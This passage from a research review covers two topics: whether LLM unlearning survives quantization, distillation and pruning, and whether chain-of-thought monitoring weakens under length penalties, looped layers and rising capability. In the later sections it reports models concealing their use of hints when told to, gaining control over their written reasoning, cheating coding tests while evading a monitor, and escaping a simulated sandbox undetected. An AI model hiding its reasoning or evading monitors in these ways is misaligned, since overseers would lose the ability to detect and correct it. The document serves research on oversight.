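averaged over all tokens for the forget text. A logit that has moved by 0.2 adds 0.3 to the sum, and one that has moved by 0.5 or more adds nothing. Mishra and Mehreen argue that separating the logits this far also forces weights across rounding boundaries.

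Their results don't support this. On the news test, verbatim recall at 4 bits was 24.4 without the extra loss and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The original model, before unlearning, scored 36.2 at 4 bits. On a second test, which used tweets labelled as true or false, the original model scored 16.2 at 4 bits and the unlearned models scored slightly higher, so there was no forgetting for the extra loss to preserve.

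The argument is probably weakest where it infers large changes in the weights from large changes in the outputs. A logit depends on many weights, so it can change a lot while each weight barely changes. If 10,000 weights each contribute to a logit with an input of 1, raising each weight by 0.00005 raises the logit by 0.5. Rounding to 4 bits would probably erase all of those weight changes.

The method in *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does much better. It looks for the layers whose feed-forward networks (the part of a transformer layer that MoE designs divide into experts) contribute most to recalling facts. Then, in a few neighbouring layers, it pushes the representations of forget text away from their original direction. To protect other knowledge, it removes the part of each update that lies along directions the retain text uses heavily. Fang and colleagues quantized the resulting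 models without further training. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions combined, and on MMLU.

| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, after KUDA | WMDP, 8 bits | WMDP, 4 bits | MMLU, after KUDA | MMLU, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 60.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 68.9 | 65.1 |

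No hazardous knowledge came back on this measure. The 4-bit models lost some general ability, especially Llama, and Fang and colleagues suggest this may be ordinary rounding damage. They don't give the 4-bit scores of the original models, which would show whether it is. They also don't quantize their RMU models, so it isn't clear whether KUDA's design matters or whether unlearning by other methods that change representations would also survive quantization. On the book test, verbatim recall rose only from 0.05 to 1.56 at 4 bits, but the score on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 62.0 to 48.0.

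Another recent method held up fairly well. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised verbatim recall on the news test by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and knowledge of the forgotten articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8. Both scores are still below those of the retrained model. Neither score rose on the book test. The catastrophic failure of 2024 therefore depends on the unlearning method and settings, and developers can avoid it. They still have to test the compressed model, because the full-precision score doesn't show whether the unlearning will survive compression.

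### Simpler optimizers

The choice of optimizer can also make a difference, even if the unlearning loss stays the same. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared optimizers that use different amounts of information. Sophia uses the gradient and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Adam uses the gradient. A 1-bit version of Adam keeps only the sign of each update, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. A zeroth-order optimizer doesn't calculate a gradient at all. It nudges all the weights in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the two losses:

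[f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / 2μ

where μ is the size of the nudge.

On the MUSE benchmark, unlearning with Sophia, Adam and 1-bit Adam worked about equally well before rounding. After 4-bit rounding, models unlearned with Sophia recovered the most removed knowledge, followed by Adam and then 1-bit Adam. The zeroth-order optimizer removed less at first and did more damage to the model's other knowledge, but less of what it removed came back than with any other optimizer.

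Lang and colleagues explain the zeroth-order result by showing that this optimizer in effect minimises the average loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights. A narrow valley has a high average, so training favours wide valleys, which rounding disturbs less. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who attribute the 1-bit result to a tolerance for noise. Another possible explanation is that moving every weight by a full step produces larger changes in weights that Adam would hardly have moved, which would also help if Zhang and colleagues' account is right.

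An optimizer that makes unlearning more resistant to rounding doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to relearning. When Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on forget text for 100 steps, the sign-based optimizers' models resisted relearning better than Adam's only occasionally, while the zeroth-order optimizer's model did so consistently. Mixing the weights of two unlearned models suggested a possible reason. Scores stayed much the same across mixtures of Adam's model and a sign-based one, so there was no barrier between them, but there was one between Adam's model and the zeroth-order one. *From Dormant to Deleted* found that a barrier between the original and unlearned weights was one of the signs of lasting removal in image classifiers.

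Lang and colleagues alternate equal numbers of Adam and zeroth-order steps, ending with the zeroth-order method, to keep that method's durability without its damage. This hybrid unlearned at least as well as Adam and better resisted both rounding and relearning. They also tested it with RMU and NPO on WMDP's biology questions, then fine-tuning on 40 forget examples for several passes. The hybrid did better than Adam and a method designed to find wide valleys in the loss. After more passes, the zeroth-order optimizer alone resisted relearning longest.

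### When distillation leaves knowledge behind

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the language to forget. They trained a second model, the oracle, on only the English text. The oracle behaves as a perfectly unlearned model should, so they trained two students to imitate it, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

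The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and taking the best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in models meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

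The two students had the same teacher, and the difference in relearning came from their starting weights. The experiment also shows that testing a model's ordinary answers cannot confirm unlearning, because two models with nearly identical answers may relearn at very different speeds.

In practice there is no oracle to copy, because making one means retraining without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore used standard methods to make the original model unlearn Korean or multiplication, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. They tried RMU, MaxEnt and a version of gradient ascent. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the text to be forgotten. The distilled students relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

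Unlearning followed by distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering does. The labelled examples used for unlearning made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation used the original training text, including the Korean, without labels. The student still sees Korean text, but the teacher's predictions on it give the student almost nothing to learn from.

However, when unlearning works poorly on the teacher, the student distilled from it is also worse. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher scored 62% on the problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should have forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but still better than its teacher.

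### Damaging a model in order to repair it

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed **UNDO**, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Unlearn the knowledge with a standard method, which gives the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights.
3. Distil the teacher into the damaged copy until it has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

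The second step replaces the weights with

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

When α is 0, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. Most experiments used β = 0.1, so the damage came mainly from shrinking the weights. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 mixed with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212.

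Lee and colleagues found that β made little difference and that even β = 0, which only shrinks the weights, can work. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor need not erase anything, but it may help by making later updates larger relative to the weights. After weights shrink to 40% of their size, an update of the same size changes them proportionally 2.5 times as much, so the distillation may overwrite more of what they stored.

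More damage made the unlearning more durable but the repair longer. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 already gave a noticeable improvement. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That is still much more compute than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but it adds little if the developer already planned to distil the model.

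UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, using α = 0.25. On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, UNDO slowed relearning for both RMU and MaxEnt under the strongest of several fine-tuning attempts. But the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods balanced lasting removal and general ability about as well.

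They blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015% of the amount Google used to train Gemma. At α = 0.35, accuracy on MMLU recovered only to 37%, compared with 55% for the original model, and at α = 0.6 it stayed at 25%, which is chance level. The small models had needed 20–35% of their pretraining data for the repair at α = 0.6. The same share for Gemma would be 400–700 billion tokens, so the explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger run.

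Unlearning before a planned distillation works only if the student's starting weights don't already contain the knowledge. Some developers make a small model by pruning a large one and then distilling into the remaining weights, which come from the original. DeepSeek used distillation to merge several specialist models into one, and a student used this way presumably starts from a pretrained model. In such cases, the oracle experiment suggests that the student would behave like an unlearned model but relearn the knowledge much as the original would.

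### Traits that pass between related models

Research on **subliminal learning** gives an independent reason to think that starting weights matter. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out anything obviously connected to the trait. A copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. Fine-tuning a different base model on the numbers generally didn't transfer the trait.

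A short calculation shows why a shared start has this effect. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs change with each weight. A small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. This calculation doesn't apply if the two models started from different weights.

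This weakens the hope that harmless-looking training data will make distillation safe, but it fits the unlearning results well. Knowledge that an unlearned teacher no longer shows is a kind of hidden trait, and distillation should not particularly push a student with unrelated random weights towards it. UNDO supports this explanation, since its students relearned more slowly the less they kept of the teacher's weights.

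A student with random weights could still share its teacher's starting point if the developer reused the random weights the teacher had before pretraining. The calculation covers only small differences, and pretraining changes weights a lot, so the risk may be slight. Drawing new random weights would avoid it without any drawback.

### Pruning before and after unlearning

Pruning a network before unlearning seems to help. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), Jia, Liu and colleagues reported that simple unlearning methods came closer to the results of full retraining when most of the network's weights had been removed. They worked mainly with image classifiers. With fewer weights to correct, unlearning accumulates less error.

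They also tried a version without a separate pruning step. It fine-tunes on the retain data and adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero. This ordinary efficiency term directly helps unlearning because, as with weight decay, weights that served only the forgotten examples shrink when the retain data don't reinforce them. But the main measures were accuracy and whether an observer could tell that the network had trained on the forgotten examples. Neither shows how fast the knowledge would return under fine-tuning.

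The effect of pruning after unlearning is harder to predict. Unlike rounding, pruning doesn't move the surviving weights back towards their old values. If it deletes every weight smaller than 0.1, a weight that unlearning changed from 0.32 to 0.33 stays at 0.33. But pruning can delete parts of the model that matter only for rare inputs, such as hazardous text. Deleting those parts would complete the unlearning if they hold the remaining knowledge, but could undo it if they suppress that knowledge. Retraining to repair the pruned model could also bring the knowledge back, since fine-tuning on unrelated data restored most of what RMU had removed from Qwen3.5 in the REX experiments.

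### Refusals after compression

Most released models are trained to refuse requests for hazardous knowledge rather than to unlearn it, so the knowledge stays in the weights. Compression could weaken this safeguard too, if it damaged refusals more than it damaged the knowledge.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues applied five compression methods to three models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to adversarial prompts. Models quantized to 4 bits kept most of their original trustworthiness, while those quantized to 3 bits or with half their weights pruned lost much of it. Moderate quantization was therefore a safer way to save memory than pruning.

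This effect is much milder than the one Zhang and colleagues found for unlearning, also at 4 bits. The reason may be that safety training changes the weights more than cautious unlearning does, though the comparison didn't test this. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) even found that moderately pruned chat models resisted jailbreak prompts better than the originals, without further training.

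Averages can hide differences between quantization methods. *Q-resafe* (2025) compared several and found that they could weaken safety, by an amount that depended partly on the sample text used to set the rounding. Its repair method retrains only the weights that matter most for safety, using the unquantized model as a guide to good answers.

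## Whether shorter or unwritten reasoning is harder to monitor

Developers save compute by shortening what a reasoning model writes before it answers, which leaves a monitor less to read. The monitor may then catch less, depending on what the model leaves out. The model may also do the same work internally without writing it down, which would be a more serious problem.

### Why pressure for brevity could matter

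When training rewards only the final answer, the only pressure on the written reasoning is to help the model reach that answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that the reasoning may therefore reveal an intention to misbehave, even if training would punish the model for showing that intention in its answer. They warn that training that acts on the reasoning itself, for example by making it shorter, could change this.

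Length penalties may lead a model to leave out steps or remarks that a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability fell during training, a developer might prefer to use an earlier version of the model.

### How a length penalty works

Anwar and colleagues used a penalty that compares a model's answers with one another. The model answers each question several times. If any of the answers is wrong, the correct ones earn 1 and the wrong ones 0, whatever their length. If all of them are correct, each answer longer than the median earns

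1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

and the rest earn 1. Length here includes both the reasoning and the final answer.

Suppose a model gives four correct answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The median is 700, so the first two earn 1. The third is 100 tokens over the median, a third of the way from the median to the longest answer, so it earns 0.67. The longest earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If one of the four had been wrong, the other three would all have earned 1.

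The penalty therefore applies only to questions the model already answers reliably, where it can presumably write less and still be correct. On those questions, the pressure to be brief is strong. Adding a 30-token remark to the 800-token answer would lower its reward from 0.67 to 0.60, more than 20 times the 0.003 reduction for a remark of the same length in the earlier example, which used a flat penalty per token. The pressure also continues as the answers get shorter, because it depends only on their relative lengths. For example, answers of 698, 699, 701 and 702 tokens would receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

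### What compression did to one model

Anwar and colleagues applied this penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 training steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one test on such questions, the median length of its reasoning fell from 681 tokens to 230. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a chain rated 3 for coverage and 4 for legibility scores 3.46. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions), MMLU-Pro and AIME, a mathematics competition.

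| Test | Monitorability, original | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 58.8% |

Monitorability fell slightly on every test. On GPQA-Diamond the score dropped by 8%, although the reasoning was about two-thirds shorter. If legibility had stayed perfect, this drop would mean that coverage fell from about 3.6 to 3.0.

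Accuracy also fell, most of all on AIME, even though the penalty never applied to questions that the model sometimes got wrong. The model must have started writing less on problems where it needed the missing steps. The drop in accuracy also suggests that it hadn't learned to do those steps without writing them out.

The researchers also tested which passages influenced the answer. They had the model continue from successive points in its own reasoning, and counted a passage as consequential if it clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before compression, 41.9% of the chains had at least one such passage, compared with 37.4% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. The average chain shrank from 71 sentences to 24, but consequential passages stayed about as frequent relative to its length. If compression had removed mainly padding,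 they should have become more frequent.

Compression also seemed to give the model more control over its reasoning. When told to follow a rule about what its chain of thought could contain, the original model complied 3.2% of the time and the compressed one 9.1%. Shorter reasoning has fewer chances to break a rule, but after an adjustment for length the compressed model still complied 6.1% of the time. These rates are low, but a model would need this kind of control to hide its reasoning.

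Anwar and colleagues propose a repair that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The size of the recovery is somewhat uncertain. Another comparison in the paper gives the repaired model a GPQA-Diamond score of 3.465, slightly below the compressed model's 3.480, presumably because the scores come from separate rounds of judging. The repair didn't reverse the increase in control. When the researchers applied it to the uncompressed model, the reasoning grew from 71 sentences to as many as 115, so some of the improvement requires more computation each time the model runs.

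The main weakness of this evidence is that the judge was rating ordinary answers to exam questions, with no misbehaviour to find, so we can't tell whether a monitor would miss more cheating after compression. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a model to pass coding tests while avoiding a monitor, and the monitor then caught only 1.4% of its cheating. The measures aren't comparable, but nothing in the compression results suggests harm on that scale.

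### Why other experiments disagree

*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found no consistent effect of length penalties on monitorability after controlling for accuracy. That control matters here because the compressed GPT-OSS-120B was less accurate as well as less monitorable. A model that often makes reasoning errors may explain its answers poorly, whatever the length of its reasoning. But lost accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the GPT-OSS-120B results, because AIME accuracy fell by 19 points and GPQA-Diamond accuracy by 6, yet monitorability fell more on GPQA-Diamond.

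The results of the experiments with misleading hints conflict more sharply. In the one that NeuronFeed reported, models mentioned hints less often when their reasoning was compressed. In the other, a length penalty made models more faithful about their use of hints. Differences in the penalties and measures can explain the conflict, but the choice of model can't, because both experiments included Qwen3-4B.

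The second experiment used a milder penalty than Anwar and colleagues did. A correct answer earned

1 − α × S(z)

where z is how far the answer's length lies from the average of the correct answers, in standard deviations, and S is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, one of the settings the researchers used, a correct answer of average length earned 0.8 and even a very long one earned more than 0.6. A long correct answer was therefore always better than a wrong one. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems seemed to hold up. However, the researchers checked this with a single attempt at each problem, so they could have missed a moderate decline.

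They counted reasoning as faithful only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain that mentioned a professor's suggestion and then promised to reason independently counted as unfaithful if the model still followed the suggestion. To see how much this definition mattered, they rescored models from an earlier study that had found length penalties harmful. Counting any mention of the hint as faithful mostly reproduced the earlier figures, but under their stricter definition, faithfulness rose with the penalty. The position of the hint in the prompt also made a large difference.

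Neither definition fully suits monitoring. A bare mention of the hint can alert a monitor, which can then compare the answer with the hint. But a false claim that the answer didn't depend on the hint might reassure the monitor. A length penalty that removes both bare mentions and false claims would look harmful under one definition and helpful under the other.

The researchers couldn't fully explain the rise in faithfulness. Short answers were already more faithful before training, so giving more of them would have raised faithfulness, but this accounted for only about 41% of the rise under the strongest penalty. The penalised model was also more likely to acknowledge using a hint when asked afterwards.

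The same experiment showed that a penalty can make a model take shortcuts. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a long text with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking each word. A monitor could still have seen the shortcut in the penalised model's chain of thought, even though the reasoning was less thorough.

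These results can all be true of the same model. Compression can remove steps from a long derivation, as it did in GPT-OSS-120B, and leave a one-sentence admission in place. Strong length penalties seem to reduce how much of its reasoning a model writes out, but whether a monitor still catches anything seems to depend on the penalty and on what the monitor is meant to detect.

### A small model that thinks longer

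OpenAI measured what monitors catch more directly in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Its score, called g-mean², takes its name from the geometric mean of two rates: the share of cases with some property that the monitor flags, and the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Squaring that mean gives their product:

g-mean² = share correctly flagged × share correctly cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work. A score based on coverage and legibility, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, does not account for false alarms.

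OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three ways to test monitorability. Researchers can change something in the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the answer changed. They can set a problem with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. Or they can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and check whether the monitor predicted it. The paper's suite has 13 such evaluations in 24 environments.

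In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The researchers varied how much effort they asked of a model and didn't train it to be brief, so this isn't quite a test of length penalties. But developers can use length penalties to create low-effort modes, as DeepSeek did, so the result is still relevant to how much monitorability those modes lose.

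OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, then gave them the same reinforcement learning. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can stay in its activations. Because larger models are also better at the tasks, OpenAI compared the models at equal ability.

Suppose a developer runs a large model at low effort and could use more compute on each answer. Letting the large model think for longer would make it more capable. Switching to a smaller model that thinks for much longer would keep ability roughly the same and make the reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the ability given up by choosing the smaller model a **monitorability tax**. A model with 10 billion active weights can write 10,000 tokens with roughly the compute that one with 100 billion needs to write 1,000. The smaller model would usually take longer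 to answer, though, because it has to write more tokens, one after another.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The ability tests covered only mathematics, science and coding, so a small model that matched a larger one on those tests might do worse on unfamiliar work.

Asking the model about its answer afterwards uses less compute. In OpenAI's tests, questions such as whether the model had used a hint made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its new chain of thought. A developer could keep reasoning short by default and ask these questions only about suspicious cases, but OpenAI tried only a few forms of question and called the results preliminary.

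OpenAI acknowledges that limits on reasoning length give models an incentive to reason less. But in two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. These runs suggest that ordinary training doesn't steadily reduce monitorability, but they don't show what effect a strong length penalty would have had.

### Reasoning in repeated layers

**Looped language models**, which run the same layers repeatedly (recurrent depth), can reason more without writing more. A model with 48 layers that loops four times needs the memory for 48 layers but the compute for 192.

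*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests how extra loops affect monitorability in Ouro, a family of small models that can run with different numbers of loops. It compares the default of four loops with six and eight. The comparison is well controlled because the weights stay the same and only the depth of computation changes.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it. If a model gets 40% of its attempts right without the guess and 80% with it, at least half of the correct answers it gives with the guess must be due to the guess. The monitor should therefore flag at least half of those correct answers. If it flags 30% of them, the monitorability score is 30/50, or 60%.

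Under ordinary prompts, extra loops didn't consistently lower the scores. When the researchers told the models to conceal their use of the guess, the number of loops did affect the scores on some tasks. These are the scores for the version of Ouro with 1.4 billion weights.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

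The other five tasks did not show this pattern. Where scores fell, the deeper models more often described the guess as a check on their own work or didn't mention it.

Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the decline in monitorability. Averaged over all eight tasks, the smaller model's responses were slightly longer with eight loops than with four. Across tasks and models, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in response length or accuracy.

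Chance may have affected some of the scores, because the researchers ran each question only four times in each condition. Suppose a guess makes no difference, but by chance a model gets two of four answers right without it and three of four with it. Under the formula, a third of the correct answers then count as due to the guess, and a monitor that rightly flags none of them scores 0. Wang and colleagues used only questions where the guess appeared to help at all three depths, which would exclude many but not all of these cases. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of OpenAI's test suite and a filter intended for this kind of noise.

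They also compared a looped model with 3 billion weights, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal what had influenced them, the ordinary models averaged between 66% and 79%, and the looped model averaged 79%. Without that instruction, the looped model scored higher than all six. The models also differ in data and training, so the comparison can't show that looping is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that a looped model must be hard to monitor. Nanbeige4.2-3B loops only twice, and all the looped models in the study are much smaller than frontier models.

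### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The public began to ask whether looping matters in frontier models in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, reports that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than those of earlier models on OpenAI's standard tests.

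Part of the reason may be that Astra writes fewer tokens, which leaves less evidence. It also has more control over what it writes. Astra followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning. Control rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking, so further training did not seem to be a concern. But by November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control. Whether training increases or reduces control seems to depend on how it is done, much as with length penalties.

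OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so when a task needed written reasoning, a monitor still had reasoning to check. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also still worked well in most tests. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity. The risk is greatest for misbehaviour that Astra can carry out without writing its reasoning down, and the range of such misbehaviour has grown.

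OpenAI says that neither recurrent depth nor direct pressure on the chain of thought caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and a lead author of the 2025 position paper, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. That paper treats shortening the reasoning as a form of direct supervision. If OpenAI means the same thing by direct pressure, its denial also covers length penalties.

Intelligence may not fully explain the decline, which was steeper than the earlier trend in capability would suggest. It was concentrated in tests where an honest chain of thought could count against the model, while on several others Astra was about as monitorable as its predecessor. A general ability to reason silently would presumably have reduced monitorability more evenly across tests, although tasks also differ in how much written reasoning they need. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural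 changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This is consistent with its account of Astra, which uses only a little recurrent depth, but a later model with more recurrent depth could be affected.

### What the UK tests add

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models from more than one developer, so its findings are less likely to depend on one company's training methods.

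In the tests that showed Astra's jump in unwritten mathematics, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to 凤凰网科技, they still struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would leave content out unprompted. Longer reasoning appears easier to monitor both because it contains more evidence and because it gives a model more chances to reveal something it was trying to leave out.

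The institute had warned in Astra's system card that some of the mathematics problems might have been in the model's training data, which would make its unwritten reasoning look stronger than it is.

In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version of Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and it refused in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

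The monitor in that test didn't read the chain of thought, so shorter or hidden reasoning can't have caused the increase. More skilful action is the obvious explanation, and it supports the view that capability makes oversight harder in several ways.

### Efficiency or capability

On present evidence, rising capability seems to reduce monitorability more than efficiency objectives do. Models' ability to reason without writing out the steps was already improving before length penalties could have affected it, and it correlates closely with perplexity. Length penalties modestly reduced monitorability in one model and appeared to increase it in others. More loops sharply reduced monitorability in a small model, but only on some tasks and mainly when the researchers told it to hide something.

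Length penalties could still do harm in future models, because their effect probably depends on capability. GPT-OSS-120B lost 19 points on AIME when it wrote less, and a developer would notice that and ease the penalty. If a model could do the same steps without writing them down, the penalty would remove reasoning that the monitor needed without lowering benchmark scores, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from those scores.

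A developer can weaken a length penalty without making the model less capable, but must pay for the extra tokens. To undo the effect of lower perplexity, the developer would have to release a weaker model, or a smaller one that thinks for longer. Efficiency may therefore be easier to address, even if it is the smaller cause.
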